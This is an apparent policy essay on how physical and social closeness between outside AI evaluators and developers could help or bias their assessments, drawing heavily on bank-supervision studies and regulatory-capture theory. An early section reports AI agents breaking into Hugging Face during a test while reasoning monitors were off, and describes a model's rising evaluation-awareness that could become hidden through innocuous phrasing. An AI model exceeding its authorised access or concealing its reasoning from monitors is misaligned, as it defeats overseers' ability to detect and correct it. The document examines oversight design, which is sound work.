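# Physical and social proximity between AI evaluators and the developers they assess

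## How closeness could help or harm an evaluator

An AI evaluator is a person or body outside an AI company that assesses the company's models or safety practices. Evaluators test, for example, whether a model could help someone break into computer systems and whether it deceives the people responsible for it. Some are government institutes, and others are nonprofits or private firms. Developers, the companies that build the models, have mostly decided for themselves which evaluators to admit and what to show them. Governments have begun to set requirements of their own. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites an Illinois law that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

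Evaluators can work from another continent, an office across town or a desk inside the company. They may have friends at the company, have worked there before or hope to work there. Older industries have long had overseers on site. American law, for instance, forbids slaughtering animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present. The worry about such arrangements is that an overseer close enough to see what is going on may also become reluctant to complain about it.

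### What testing from outside misses

Outside evaluators have mostly tested AI by sending questions and tasks to a finished or nearly finished model over the internet, through an interface much like the one paying customers use. This is a reasonable way to learn what a model can do, but it reveals little about how the developer uses it. Developers use their strongest models internally to write code, run experiments and help train the next model, sometimes with fewer restrictions than the public version has. How risky this is depends on factors outside the model: which systems an AI agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) can access, whether software monitors it, and whether anyone reads the alerts in time.

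OpenAI has said that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of its internal traffic. But in July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. According to Charnock and colleagues, the monitors that read the agents' reasoning were not running on tests of that type. An outside evaluator who could only question the model could not have found that gap.

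An evaluator who receives only the final version of a model may similarly miss behaviour that appeared during training. During one stretch of training, the rate at which OpenAI's model o3 remarked that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20%. Such behaviour can become hidden again before training ends if the model learns to phrase its reasoning innocuously.

### Degrees of closeness

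Physical proximity is how near evaluators work to the people they assess. An evaluator in the same city as the developer can meet its staff for lunch and hire people who do not want to move. An evaluator in the same building runs into the developer's staff in the lift but has no right to enter their offices. One who makes periodic visits is inside those offices for days or weeks at a time. The closest arrangement is a permanent desk there. An official who regularly works at the site he or she inspects is called a resident inspector.

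Social proximity covers friendships, shared workplaces, former employers and likely future jobs. A shared former employer may mean little more than a common vocabulary and a few contacts. Friendship adds loyalty, and hoping for a job gives the evaluator a personal stake in the developer's opinion of them. Researchers can measure social proximity. Young, Marple and Heilman (2017), in *Beyond the Revolving Door*, used network analysis to estimate the social distance between financial firms and their regulators, and asked whether closer firms lobbied more often. Physical and social proximity often, but not always, go together. An evaluator in London who spent five years at a Californian developer is socially closer to it than an evaluator with no previous ties to it who started working in its office last week.

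Independence is the freedom to investigate, reach conclusions and publish them without fearing or favouring the developer being assessed. An evaluator can be independent without appearing so, as when a scrupulous tester is married to one of the developer's engineers, and can also appear independent without being so.

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. Their permissions are close to those of the developer's own staff who do similar risk work, so people in the field call this employee-like access. Anthropic and OpenAI both began hosting such assessments in 2026.

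### What an evaluator could gain by being near

Much of what an evaluator wants to know is soft information, meaning knowledge that is hard to write down. The engineer who built a monitoring system knows which parts of it are weak. Someone who attends the meeting where a company decides to deploy a model can see whether the decision follows the written procedure. Charnock and colleagues add that staff chatting with an on-site reviewer may mention concerns they have not raised with management.

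Proximity also makes it easier to ask follow-up questions. Evaluators who visited OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in had to ask how the company had assembled the data they were analysing, and then requested a fuller set of transcripts. They could have done both by email, but a question that takes a minute in person can take days through a formal channel, particularly if the answer is confidential, and evaluators end up not asking some questions at all.

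For security reasons, a developer may be willing to show evaluators material in its own building that it would never send to another city. Testing sensitive systems remotely means sending passwords and access keys over the internet, and a thief who intercepted them could copy the model or remove its safeguards. On site, the developer can insist on company laptops, locked rooms and escorts. Bank supervisors already work under similar arrangements. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank on site, the bank must provide a lockable room, and the inspectors can have read-only access to its systems.

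Being near developers can also help an evaluation body hire. Few people understand how the most advanced models are built and run, and many of those who do have worked for a developer. A body with an office near the developers can recruit from this pool without asking anyone to relocate. Charnock and colleagues think that excluding everyone with past ties to a developer would be impractical and undesirable because the pool is so small. A body that hires the best-informed people will therefore tend to hire those with the closest social ties to developers.

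Charnock and colleagues accept that an evaluator could in theory have employee-like access from home, as remote employees do, and they name deeper access to sensitive information as the main benefit. Much of what people credit to closeness may therefore come from the access permissions that accompany it. Working on site matters most for soft information and for anything the developer refuses to let out of the building.

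### What could go wrong

Staff may speak less freely when an evaluator is around, censoring themselves or moving awkward discussions to channels the evaluator cannot see. They may also confide in the evaluator during informal contact, such as over coffee. Charnock and colleagues list both effects without settling which is larger. That presumably depends on whether staff see the evaluator as an ally or an informant.

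An evaluator may also fear losing access. A developer that admits evaluators voluntarily can decline to invite them back after a harsh report, and an organisation whose work depends on being inside the developer could lose a great deal. A remote tester who wants early access to the next model is in much the same position.

Familiarity can bias an evaluator's report even when nobody has threatened the evaluator, who may still believe everything in it. After a year of eating lunch with the developer at the next desk, an evaluator finds it harder to write that the developer did careless work, and easier to accept a promise that the team will fix the problem next month.

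### Capture through interest and through outlook

The bad outcome is usually called capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests or share the outlook of those it oversees, with or without corruption. *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, defines regulatory capture as a regulator acting in the interest of the industry rather than the public. It mentions future job offers as one cause.

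Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a much stricter test for capture. Anyone alleging it should first define the public interest in a way that evidence could refute. They should then show that policy moved away from that interest towards the industry's, and that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about. Carpenter and Moss want this rigour because they think people diagnose capture far too readily, often from little more than a suggestive story. Their complaint is fair, but their test would miss an evaluator who drifts into sympathy with a developer that never sought it, even though the public would be no better informed than if the developer had. The broader definition suits the question of closeness better, as long as one remembers that capture in that sense is hard to prove.

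Theories of capture differ over what leads a regulator to favor the industry it oversees. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the classic account of capture through interest, Stigler argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its regulation and has it run "primarily for its benefit". One of his examples is the weight limits that American states put on trucks when trucks began to compete with railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed 14,000-pound loads on trucks that served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on those that served two or more and so competed with the trains. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though it is now hard to discuss the idea without him.

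Stigler's argument applies even if the regulator and the industry dislike each other or never meet. A developer that pays an evaluator's fees has this kind of influence over the evaluator, however distant the two are.

Closeness itself can contribute to capture by shaping an evaluator's outlook. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, asked why American bank regulators so often sided with the banks before 2008 even though many of them sincerely thought they were serving the public. He proposed that regulators lean towards the views of people they see as part of their own group or higher in status, and of people in their social networks. He based this partly on experiments. In one, Swiss officer trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than members of others, although the army had assigned them to platoons at random. In another, participants offered more money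 to people with "star" status, although the researchers had in effect assigned that status at random.

Kwak also tells a story from 2010, when staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. That person, who worked for the bank's regular regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you." Kwak explains that such regulators usually keep a group of staff on site at the largest institutions.

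The anecdote is a single case, and the experiments involve students and soldiers rather than inspectors. Kwak concedes that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, because people always have several reasons for their beliefs. He answers that rules written only against bribery and similar inducements leave cultural capture unaddressed.

*In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) examined the attitudes of Australian nursing home inspectors and found that people use "capture" for three distinct things: identification with the industry, sympathy with the problems of particular homes, and a lack of toughness. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to hold less tough attitudes. Hoping for an industry job, rather than having had one, predicted identification and sympathy. But neither attitudes nor career histories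 explained much about how tough inspectors were in actual enforcement, so an inspector can apparently sympathize with a home and still report its violations.

An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer might go easy on it. This requires no agreement that someone could later expose, because both sides can see which former evaluators got hired. The evaluator might instead try to impress the developer by finding problems that others missed. Zheng (2015), in *The revolving door*, reported that a growing body of studies on officials who move between government and industry finds either no conclusive sign of capture or more aggressive regulation. Eckstein, Granov and Shillo (2026), in *Leave the Door Open?*, complain that the debate still treats all such moves as the same practice. An evaluator's incentive surely depends on whether the developer wants to hire a skilled tester or someone sympathetic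 to it.

### Seeing a fault and reporting it

Research on financial auditing offers a simple way to put the gains and the harms on one scale. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined the quality of an audit as the joint probability that the auditor will discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count this among the two most cited definitions in their field. For an AI evaluator it becomes:

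chance a fault becomes known = chance the evaluator sees it × chance the evaluator reports it, having seen it

In a hypothetical example, a remote evaluator sees 30% of a developer's faults and reports 95% of those, so 28.5% become known. A resident evaluator sees 70% but has become a little lenient and reports only 80% of those, so 56% become known. The resident reveals almost twice as many faults, and would do worse than the remote evaluator only if the resident's reporting rate fell below about 41% (28.5 ÷ 70).

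That generous margin depends on the assumption that moving in more than doubles what the evaluator sees. If the resident saw only 36%, the break-even reporting rate would be 79%, and a small drop in reporting would wipe out the gain. What the evaluator sees and how much they report are also linked in practice. Interest mostly lowers reporting, because the evaluator knows about the fault and keeps quiet. A shared outlook can lower both, since someone who has absorbed the developer's idea of normal practice may see a fault without recognising it as one.

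The average can mislead even when the numbers are right. Suppose 10 of every 100 faults are serious, and both evaluators see serious and minor faults at the same rate.

| Evaluator | Faults seen | Faults made known | Grave faults seen | Grave faults made known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | 30 | 28.5 | 3 | 2.85 |
| Resident, equally soft on all faults | 70 | 56 | 7 | 5.6 |
| Resident, softest on grave faults | 70 | 56 | 7 | 2 |

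Both residents report 80% of what they see. The one in the last row reports nearly all the minor faults but leaves five of the seven grave ones unreported, which is worse than the remote evaluator does.

Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, modelled a manager who can bribe an auditor to stay silent, and showed that a heavier punishment for the manager raises the bribe the manager may offer. A developer can offer an evaluator goodwill, continued access or a job instead of a bribe, so there is some reason to expect it to press hardest over the findings that would hurt it most. But an evaluator who hides a serious fault risks ruin if the fault later causes an accident, and few people would find it easy to live with having hidden it. A count of published findings cannot show which pressure is stronger, because the evaluator could publish a long list of small problems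 in either case.

A resident evaluator's presence may also raise public trust by more than it should. Suppose the public thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular grave fault exists, and the evaluator then reports nothing. If the evaluator is remote, that probability should fall to about 42%. If the evaluator is a resident, people who assume that residents report everything they see will lower it to 23%, but for the resident in the last row of the table the correct figure is 44%. The public would be much more confident than with a remote evaluator, despite having slightly less reason to be, and less inclined to ask for a law or a second opinion. Carpenter and Moss call capture "weak" when regulation still does more good than having none, and "strong" when the public would be better off scrapping or replacing it. Misplaced trust could make capture strong even when the evaluator reports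 some real faults.

In 1892, a railway president wanted to get rid of the new federal commission that supervised the railways. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised him in a letter to keep it, because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Olney expected the commission to adopt "the business and railroad view of things" as it got older. Carpenter and Moss observe that the letter, which scholars have quoted ever since as proof of capture, proves only that one interested party predicted it.

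## What happened when bank supervisors moved nearer or farther away

Some of the best evidence on how distance affects oversight comes from American bank supervision. Thousands of small banks follow much the same rules, but their examiners drive to them from offices at varying distances. Economists have studied what banks did after an agency closed an office, and have compared the ratings that near and distant examiners gave. Banks should become more cautious after their examiners move away if closeness mainly makes examiners lenient, but take more risk if closeness mainly helps examiners see what is going on.

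Three federal agencies supervise US banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises banks with a national charter. The Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises those that have not. State-chartered banks also have a state supervisor. Each federal agency has local offices from which examiners travel to the banks. In most of this research, "near" therefore means a shorter drive to a bank that examiners visit from time to time, not a permanent posting inside it.

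### Banks that lost their local office

Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage (2024), in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, worked out where the agencies' offices had been from old annual reports and archived websites. They found 11 offices that closed for good between 2004 and 2011: five belonging to the FDIC, five to the OCC and one to the Federal Reserve. They then compared 278 banks that had lost their office with 140 banks in the same counties that had a different supervising office. The comparison ran from two years before each closure to two years after. All the banks had less than $1 billion in assets, and before the closures the average bank in either group was about 96 km from its supervisor. In outline, the calculation was:

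effect of a closure = change at banks that lost their office − change at their neighbours

Subtracting the neighbours' change removes the effect of anything that hit the whole county, such as a housing boom. The results would still be misleading if agencies tended to close offices whose banks were already in trouble. Lim and colleagues checked, and neither the risk, the profits nor the size of an office's banks predicted its closure. In all but one case, the closed office was the one nearest to a regional main office, and there is some evidence that agencies closed such offices when the main office's workload was shrinking.

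After a closure, the affected banks' loans rose by 6 to 10 percentage points as a share of their assets, from about 59%. Much of the growth was in commercial real estate, which regulators consider particularly risky, while ordinary business loans and personal loans shrank. To measure overall risk, Lim and colleagues used a standard score:

z-score = log[(return on assets + equity ÷ assets) ÷ standard deviation of return on assets]

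The ratio inside the square brackets is the number of standard deviations by which a bank's return could fall before the bank became insolvent, and it was about 116 for the median bank. After a closure, the z-score fell by 19% to 32% of its average. Because the z-score is a logarithm, even the smallest estimate would mean a large drop in the ratio, from 116 to about 48 for the median bank. A bank at 48 is still far from failing, but its profits have become much more erratic relative to the cushion that absorbs its losses.

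The increase in lending was not necessarily bad, because the old supervisors might have been too strict. The financial crisis of 2008–09 gave some indication of whether the new loans were sound. Six of the 11 offices had closed by 2007. During the crisis, the banks that had lost them had more seriously overdue loans and larger write-offs than would otherwise be expected, by 17% and 38% of the crisis average respectively. Their chance of failing was also about 5 percentage points higher. That estimate is weaker evidence than the loan losses because only 11 of the 370 banks in this count failed, so a few more or fewer failures could change it a great deal.

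Banks set money aside for loans they expect to go bad, and they are tempted to set aside too little because that makes their profits look higher. After a supervisory office closed, the banks it had supervised set aside less, and the amounts predicted later bad loans less accurately. These banks also paid larger dividends. Lim and colleagues infer that nearby supervisors had understood the loans well enough to challenge optimistic figures. Closeness ought to help with this, because judging whether borrowers will repay depends partly on soft information, such as the quality of a bank's managers and the state of the local economy. The banks' returns also fell relative to their risk, which Lim and colleagues attribute to losing the supervisors' advice.

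### Was it the distance?

When an agency closes an office, it may move the old examiners to another office or give the banks to examiners who have never seen them. Banks may therefore be responding to the loss of people who knew them rather than to the added distance. Lim and colleagues found that lending rose more at banks whose distance from their supervisor grew more. Risk also rose more at these banks, although that result was no longer statistically significant in their strictest comparison. They found no effect among the fifth of affected banks whose distance grew least. They conclude that the disruption of a handover cannot explain the results.

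Another of their tests, however, casts doubt on distance as the full explanation. They could not observe which office supervised each bank, so they assumed it was the right agency's nearest office. To check this, they repeated the analysis on the fifth of banks with the smallest difference in distance between their nearest and second-nearest offices, where a mistake was most likely. The estimates were mostly similar. But when one of these banks lost its office, the next was barely farther away, so the bank's behaviour should hardly have changed if distance alone mattered. Perhaps some of these banks never belonged to the office that closed, or perhaps losing familiar examiners matters even when the new ones have no farther to drive.

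The timing is also odd. Lending and risk had changed by roughly their full amount in the year of the closure, even though a bank's stock of loans usually changes slowly and the risk score looks back over three years. Still, closures were followed by more risk in nearly every version of the analysis, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that local examiners had mostly been protecting their banks. The study is less convincing on how much of the change came from distance.

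Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, studied how closures of OCC field offices affected banks, mainly their leverage, the extent to which a bank funds itself with debt instead of its owners' money. The more leveraged a bank is, the smaller the losses that can make it fail. After a closure, the affected banks paid out cash, increased their leverage and lent more than similar banks at the same time and place. An earlier summary of the work on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (2017), reports stronger effects where the supervisors' driving time had increased.

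This is only partly an independent confirmation, because both studies cover OCC closures in overlapping years. Lim and colleagues also left out some closures that Gopalan and colleagues counted, in which another office opened in the same county within a year or an office seemed to close and reopen repeatedly. Those records may reflect a temporary move or a mistake. Including them would probably make the measured effect too small, since some banks counted as affected would not have lost a nearby office.

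The two studies also differ on capital. Lim and colleagues found no clear change in the banks' equity relative to their risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier assets more heavily. If the banks had taken on more debt and riskier loans, that ratio should have fallen. Lim and colleagues suggest that banks may be able to manage their reported ratios more easily when supervisors know less about their loans. That would explain the difference, but neither study proves it.

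### What distance costs the bank

Distance may also raise a bank's costs. Veuger and Wilson (2013), in *Can regulatory oversight help firm performance?*, studied American community banks from 2001 to 2010. Because the supervisory agencies' territories overlap, neighboring banks can be at different distances from their supervisors. Administrative costs were about 20% higher for each additional hour of travel between a bank and its supervisor's field office, but compliance outcomes were no different.

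Veuger and Wilson's explanation is that many banking rules are open-ended, so a bank has to find out what its supervisor will accept, which takes more effort when the supervisor is far away. The extra cost at distant banks was smaller in larger supervisory territories, which they attribute to banks learning from one another. A later version, *Information Frictions in Uncertain Regulatory Environments*, again reports higher costs at distant banks.

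Distant banks seem to comply just as well, yet banks took more risk after their supervisors' offices closed. One possible explanation is that a bank can obey the rules and still choose riskier loans. The studies also made different comparisons. Veuger and Wilson compared banks near their supervisors with banks farther away, while Lim and colleagues studied banks whose supervisors moved. A bank that has always been far from its supervisor may have spent years building up the paperwork that distance requires. It may also be in a remote place where administration costs more for other reasons, although the overlapping territories should remove some of that difference.

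The cost finding seems especially relevant to AI, where people haven't agreed on exactly what counts as adequate safety work. A developer that can easily ask what an evaluator expects may waste less effort guessing, but it also gets more chances to argue for an easier interpretation.

### What nearby examiners put in their ratings

*Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) looks at the examiners' own judgements, using confidential ratings from 25,245 Federal Reserve examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) between 2005 and 2023. The ratings run from 1 (strong) to 5 (unsatisfactory). All four authors work for the Federal Reserve, so they had data that outsiders cannot easily check, and they may have some interest in finding that its supervision is useful.

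They built a statistical model to predict each rating from the company's previous rating and its financial reports, adding share-price data where it existed. The model explained 70% to 80% of the variation in ratings. They then measured how far each examiner had departed from it:

departure = |rating the examiner gave − rating the model predicted, rounded to a whole grade|

Ratings differed from the model's predictions by an average of 0.219 grades. If nearly all of these differences were a single grade, about 22 in every 100 exams ended with a rating the model did not predict. The differences were smaller when examiners were far away, when they worked off site, and when the company's shares traded publicly.

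| Type of exam or company | How much smaller the departure was, in grades | Share of the average departure |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner's office farther away than the median | 0.021 | 10% |
| Examiner's office more than 50 miles away, compared with under 25 | 0.033 | 15% |
| Exam off site | 0.027 | 12% |
| Exam off site and office more than 50 miles away | 0.07 | About a third |
| Company publicly traded | 0.042 | About 20% |

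These effects are modest. Taking an exam off site changed the result in about three cases out of 100, under the same assumption about single grades. Nearly all of the effect was at privately held companies, where an off-site exam reduced the departure by 0.043 grades. It made almost no difference at publicly traded companies, presumably because investors and analysts had already made much of the relevant information public.

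A larger departure from the model's rating might mean that an examiner knows more. By questioning the managers and reading the loan files, the examiner may have found a problem that the accounts conceal. But it could equally mean that the examiner is biased, having come to like or dislike the managers. The measure ignores whether the examiner's rating is higher or lower than the model's, so it cannot distinguish an examiner who found a problem from one who favoured a friend. A small departure is also ambiguous, because the model relies heavily on the previous rating and will usually agree with an examiner who simply repeats last year's grade.

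Beyhaghi and colleagues give several reasons to favour knowledge over bias as the explanation. One is that on-site work matters most at private companies, where public information is scarcest and an examiner has the most to learn. That fits their view, but scarce information also leaves more room for bias, because fewer outsiders can question a strange rating.

They also tested whether the Federal Reserve was sending certain examiners to companies it already suspected. If it was, an off-site exam last year or a change of examiner next year should help predict this year's departure, but neither did. Another test used only exams where a company had changed examiner, which they describe as comparing the same bank under different examiners. Distance still mattered in these exams, but the off-site effect disappeared, perhaps because few companies switched between on-site and off-site exams. However,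 the results table lists no separate baseline for each bank, so lasting differences between near and distant banks could still affect the results. A different version of the analysis did include such baselines, and the off-site effect remained there, at 0.026 grades.

Some examiners are tougher than others. One who had been a full grade harsher than the model at other companies tended to be about a quarter of a grade harsher at the next. Beyhaghi and colleagues therefore removed each examiner's usual toughness and tested whether the remaining departures from the model predicted what companies did the following year. After a rating one grade worse than expected, companies reduced their assets by 5.6% and held more capital. The researchers take this as evidence that the ratings contained private information.

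I would not go that far, one might say, on the strength of a company's reaction alone.

A poor rating can bring restrictions on dividends and mergers whether or not the company deserved it, so a company that shrinks afterwards may only be reacting to the rating. Adjusting for an examiner's usual toughness also does not remove any favoritism toward a particular company, which is the bias expected from closeness.

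The results after unexpectedly mild ratings fit less well with Beyhaghi and colleagues' view. If examiners had been mild because they knew a company was sounder than it looked, its bad loans should not have increased, but they rose by 0.1 percentage points of assets, against an average of 1.3%. Either the examiners had missed something or their mildness let the company take more risk. A more direct test would compare how well nearby and distant examiners' departures from expected ratings predict later trouble, but Beyhaghi and colleagues do not report one.

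An appendix to the study gives some evidence on whether nearby examiners are lenient. Allowing for the companies' finances, examiners based farther away gave ratings about 0.02 grades better, and off-site exams produced ratings about 0.07 grades better, so nearby and on-site examiners were slightly tougher. The 0.07 could be too high, because the Federal Reserve may choose healthier companies for off-site exams in ways the financial data do not capture. Even so, the direction of the results is the opposite of what one would expect if familiarity made examiners lenient.

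Ratings depended far more on when an exam took place than on the supervisor's distance from the bank. At the low point during the 2008–09 crisis, the average rating was 0.28 grades milder than the model predicted, and in 2014 it was 0.08 grades harsher. An AI evaluator's distance from a developer may matter less than whether everyone around the evaluator currently thinks the industry is safe.

### State and federal supervisors at the same banks

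The best-known evidence against local supervision comes from *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014). Many state-chartered banks alternate between a federal and a state supervisor on a fixed schedule. Because weaker banks can't choose the gentler supervisor, researchers can compare how the two agencies treat the same bank under the same rules. According to Lim and colleagues' summary, Agarwal and his co-authors found that state supervisors were more lenient, which they attribute mainly to the states' greater concern for the local economy.

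That explanation concerns the agencies' goals more than how well their staff know the bankers. A state official who fears that a strict rating will cut off credit to local businesses has a reason to be lenient even if they have never met the bank's managers. Agarwal and his co-authors also found that differences in the agencies' resources contributed. The comparison is a poor test of distance because federal examiners work from local offices too.

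Different aims at the two kinds of agency explain the results in *Inconsistent Regulators* more plausibly than nearness alone. If nearness were enough to cause leniency, examiners from a single agency should be more lenient when they are closer to a bank, but the Federal Reserve's nearby examiners were, if anything, slightly tougher. Local ties may still reinforce the difference in aims, since living in a place may make an official care about its economy.

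State supervisors seem to provide some protection despite their leniency. In the study of office closures, banks supervised by the OCC increased their lending and risk more than banks supervised by the FDIC or the Federal Reserve. Lim and colleagues point out that the OCC's banks have no state supervisor overseeing them when a federal office closes.

Banks also have some choice of supervisor because they can change charter. Lim and colleagues cite Rezende (2014), who found that banks received better ratings after switching regulators but also failed more often. A supervisor that can lose a bank to another regulator has a reason to be lenient, however near or far it is, much like an AI evaluator that fears losing access.

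Europe also provides contrary evidence. In late 2014, the European Central Bank took over direct supervision of about 130 of Europe's most important banks from national authorities. According to the studies that Lim and colleagues review, these banks then reduced their lending compared with banks that stayed under national supervision, and also reduced their leverage. Moving authority farther away seems to have made them more cautious. Lim and colleagues suggest that for large international banks, a central supervisor's scale helps more and knowledge of local markets matters less. A central supervisor can also stop such banks from exploiting differences between countries' rules. The leading AI developers are more like these banks than like American community banks, so the results from community banks may not apply to them.

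### More examiners or nearer ones

An office move in 1983 helps to separate the effect of nearness from the effect of the amount of supervision. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) examines the move of the ninth district's Federal Home Loan Bank from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, Texas. The bank supervised thrifts, which are savings institutions that specialise in home loans. According to Lim and colleagues, most of the examiners quit, and the affected thrifts became riskier.

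Thrifts around Dallas took on more risk even though the supervisor's office had moved closer to them. The likelier cause is that too few examiners were left to do the work, and that those who quit took their knowledge of the thrifts with them. This was one abrupt event in one district, so something else happening there at the time could have contributed. But other evidence also suggests that the amount of supervision matters. Lim and colleagues cite Rezende and Wu (2014), who used the size thresholds that determine how often American regulators must examine a bank on site, and found that banks examined more often performed better.

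The studies of office closures are harder to interpret because a longer distance can itself reduce the amount of supervision. Unless an agency hires more staff, longer drives leave its examiners less time to examine banks. An agency that kept up its hours at each bank might avoid some of the harm.

The move to Dallas also suggests that an AI evaluator that relocated to be near developers might lose experienced staff who did not want to move, which would offset the hiring advantage of the new location. If most of them left, as in Little Rock, the shorter trip to the developer would not make up for losing them.

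## Examiners who work inside the largest American banks

The examiners in the office-closure studies drove to small banks for visits. The largest American banks have federal supervisors assigned to them all year round, many with desks inside the bank. Anthropic has likened the evaluators it hosts to these resident examiners. Unlike AI evaluators, resident examiners have a track record going back decades, and the law gives them powers that no AI evaluator has.

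### What the examiners do all year

A large banking company usually has at least two teams of examiners, one from the OCC, which supervises its national bank, and one from the Federal Reserve, which supervises the parent company. In March 2018, according to GAO, the OCC had about 720 examiners for 20 large banks, an average of 36 per bank. An examiner-in-charge leads each team, and team leads run smaller groups that cover particular risks. Federal law requires a full on-site examination at least every 12 months, which the OCC carries out as a series of narrower examinations of single products or risks. Between examinations, the team meets the bank's managers and follows what the bank is doing.

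OCC examiners may by law look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its staff under oath, and the bank cannot remove them. The Bank Policy Institute's *The Bank Examination Problem, and How to Fix It* (2024) reproduces a letter in which M&T, a regional bank, described the workload to its shareholders. Six agencies examined M&T 27 times in 2016. They sent more than 1,200 requests for information before their visits and another 2,500 during them, and M&T handed over more than 325,000 pages.

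An examiner who notices something worrying usually cannot turn it straight into a formal criticism. Findings and ratings generally come from examinations, not day-to-day monitoring, according to the Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Supervisory Cycle*. (LISCC was until recently the name of its programme for the largest banks.) A resident examiner's informal observations therefore serve mostly as reasons to examine something.

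Examiners' main tool is the "matter requiring attention", a confidential instruction to fix a problem. At the Federal Reserve, several people may have a say before a bank receives one. The *LISCC Program Operating Manual* (2025) describes a dedicated team for each company and other teams that each cover one subject, such as liquidity, across all companies. Programme leaders vet what examiners want to tell a bank and can refer important messages to more senior officials. Above them, an operating committee chaired by an official in Washington recommends ratings and enforcement actions. Leaders are supposed to document major disagreements and escalate them if necessary.

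Formal enforcement actions against banks are usually public, but ratings and matters requiring attention are secret. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, complains that the agencies treat any disclosure of examination material as criminal theft of government property. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a year without public enforcement actions means that a bank was sound or that its examiners were lenient.

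### Which banks have a team inside now

There does not seem to be a public list of the banks where examiners have permanent desks. The Federal Reserve's *Global Systemically Important Banks* names the eight companies in its top programme as of February 2026: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley, State Street and Wells Fargo. Each has a dedicated team, but the team can work from the Federal Reserve's own offices. Fortune (2015) relayed a report that the Federal Reserve had been recalling some teams from the banks.

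GAO found in 2019 that some of the OCC's large-bank teams worked in OCC offices and others inside the banks. When the Trump administration ordered civil servants back to their workplaces, the OCC told its staff to work either from their office or on site at their bank, according to American Banker's *Bank regulators fight for desks as OCC returns to NYC tower*. The Manhattan office described in the article oversees JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup, among others.

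The Bank Policy Institute went further in 2024, stating that examiners were resident at "all large banks". The institute wants lighter supervision, so it has a reason to stress the burden, but its members presumably know whether examiners work in their buildings.

### Deference at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, or New York Fed, does much of the Federal Reserve's supervision of Wall Street banks. After the 2008 crisis, the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim interviewed about two dozen people at the New York Fed and delivered his *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* in 2009. The report stayed internal until the official commission on the financial crisis released it.

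Many of the people Beim interviewed thought supervisors had deferred too much to the banks, looking less hard for problems and not pressing the ones they found. One said capture had set in within three weeks of starting the job. But the interviewees complained at least as much about the New York Fed itself. They said staff were afraid to contradict their superiors, and decisions needed so much agreement that criticisms got watered down and nobody felt personally responsible afterwards. Beim advised the New York Fed to hire experts who would speak up, even if some were difficult colleagues.

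The Federal Reserve Bank of New York hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who had worked in bank compliance, as one of its specialist examiners. She joined its team at Goldman Sachs in the autumn of 2011 and stayed for about seven months, during which she secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. The news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in September 2014.

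In one case, the Spanish bank Santander paid Goldman to hold some shares for it, which helped Santander appear to meet new capital requirements. Michael Silva, the senior New York Fed official at Goldman, called the deal "legal but shady". His team gently raised it with Goldman's executives. Afterwards, a colleague worried that pushing harder might discourage Goldman from volunteering such information in future.

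The other concerned conflicts of interest. In its guidance, the Federal Reserve expected large banks to manage these across the whole company, and Segarra concluded that Goldman had no policy that met this standard. Silva pressed her to soften her conclusion because Goldman had a document it called a policy. She refused, and the New York Fed dismissed her soon afterwards. By her account, her superiors no longer trusted her not to substitute her own judgement for everyone else's.

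The New York Fed rejected the allegations about its supervision and said it had fired Segarra purely for poor performance. She had sued in 2013 under a law that protects whistleblowers. A federal judge dismissed the case in April 2014 because the law covers only reports of violations of laws or regulations, and the guidance on conflicts of interest was advisory. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2015. No court decided whether Segarra was right about Goldman or why she lost her job.

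The recordings cover one team over a few months. The person who made them was in dispute with her employer, and journalists chose the extracts. But these limitations do not easily explain why supervisors who could demand any document worried about whether the bank would keep confiding in them.

### The London Whale

In 2012, JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The press nicknamed the trader at the centre of the losses the "London Whale" because his positions were so large. He worked for the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits.

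About 65 OCC examiners and 40 from the New York Fed were stationed at JPMorgan at the time, roughly one for every 2,500 of the bank's approximately 260,000 employees. According to *The New York Times*, neither agency had put anyone in the Chief Investment Office, in London or in New York, so examiners based at the bank were not necessarily near the problem.

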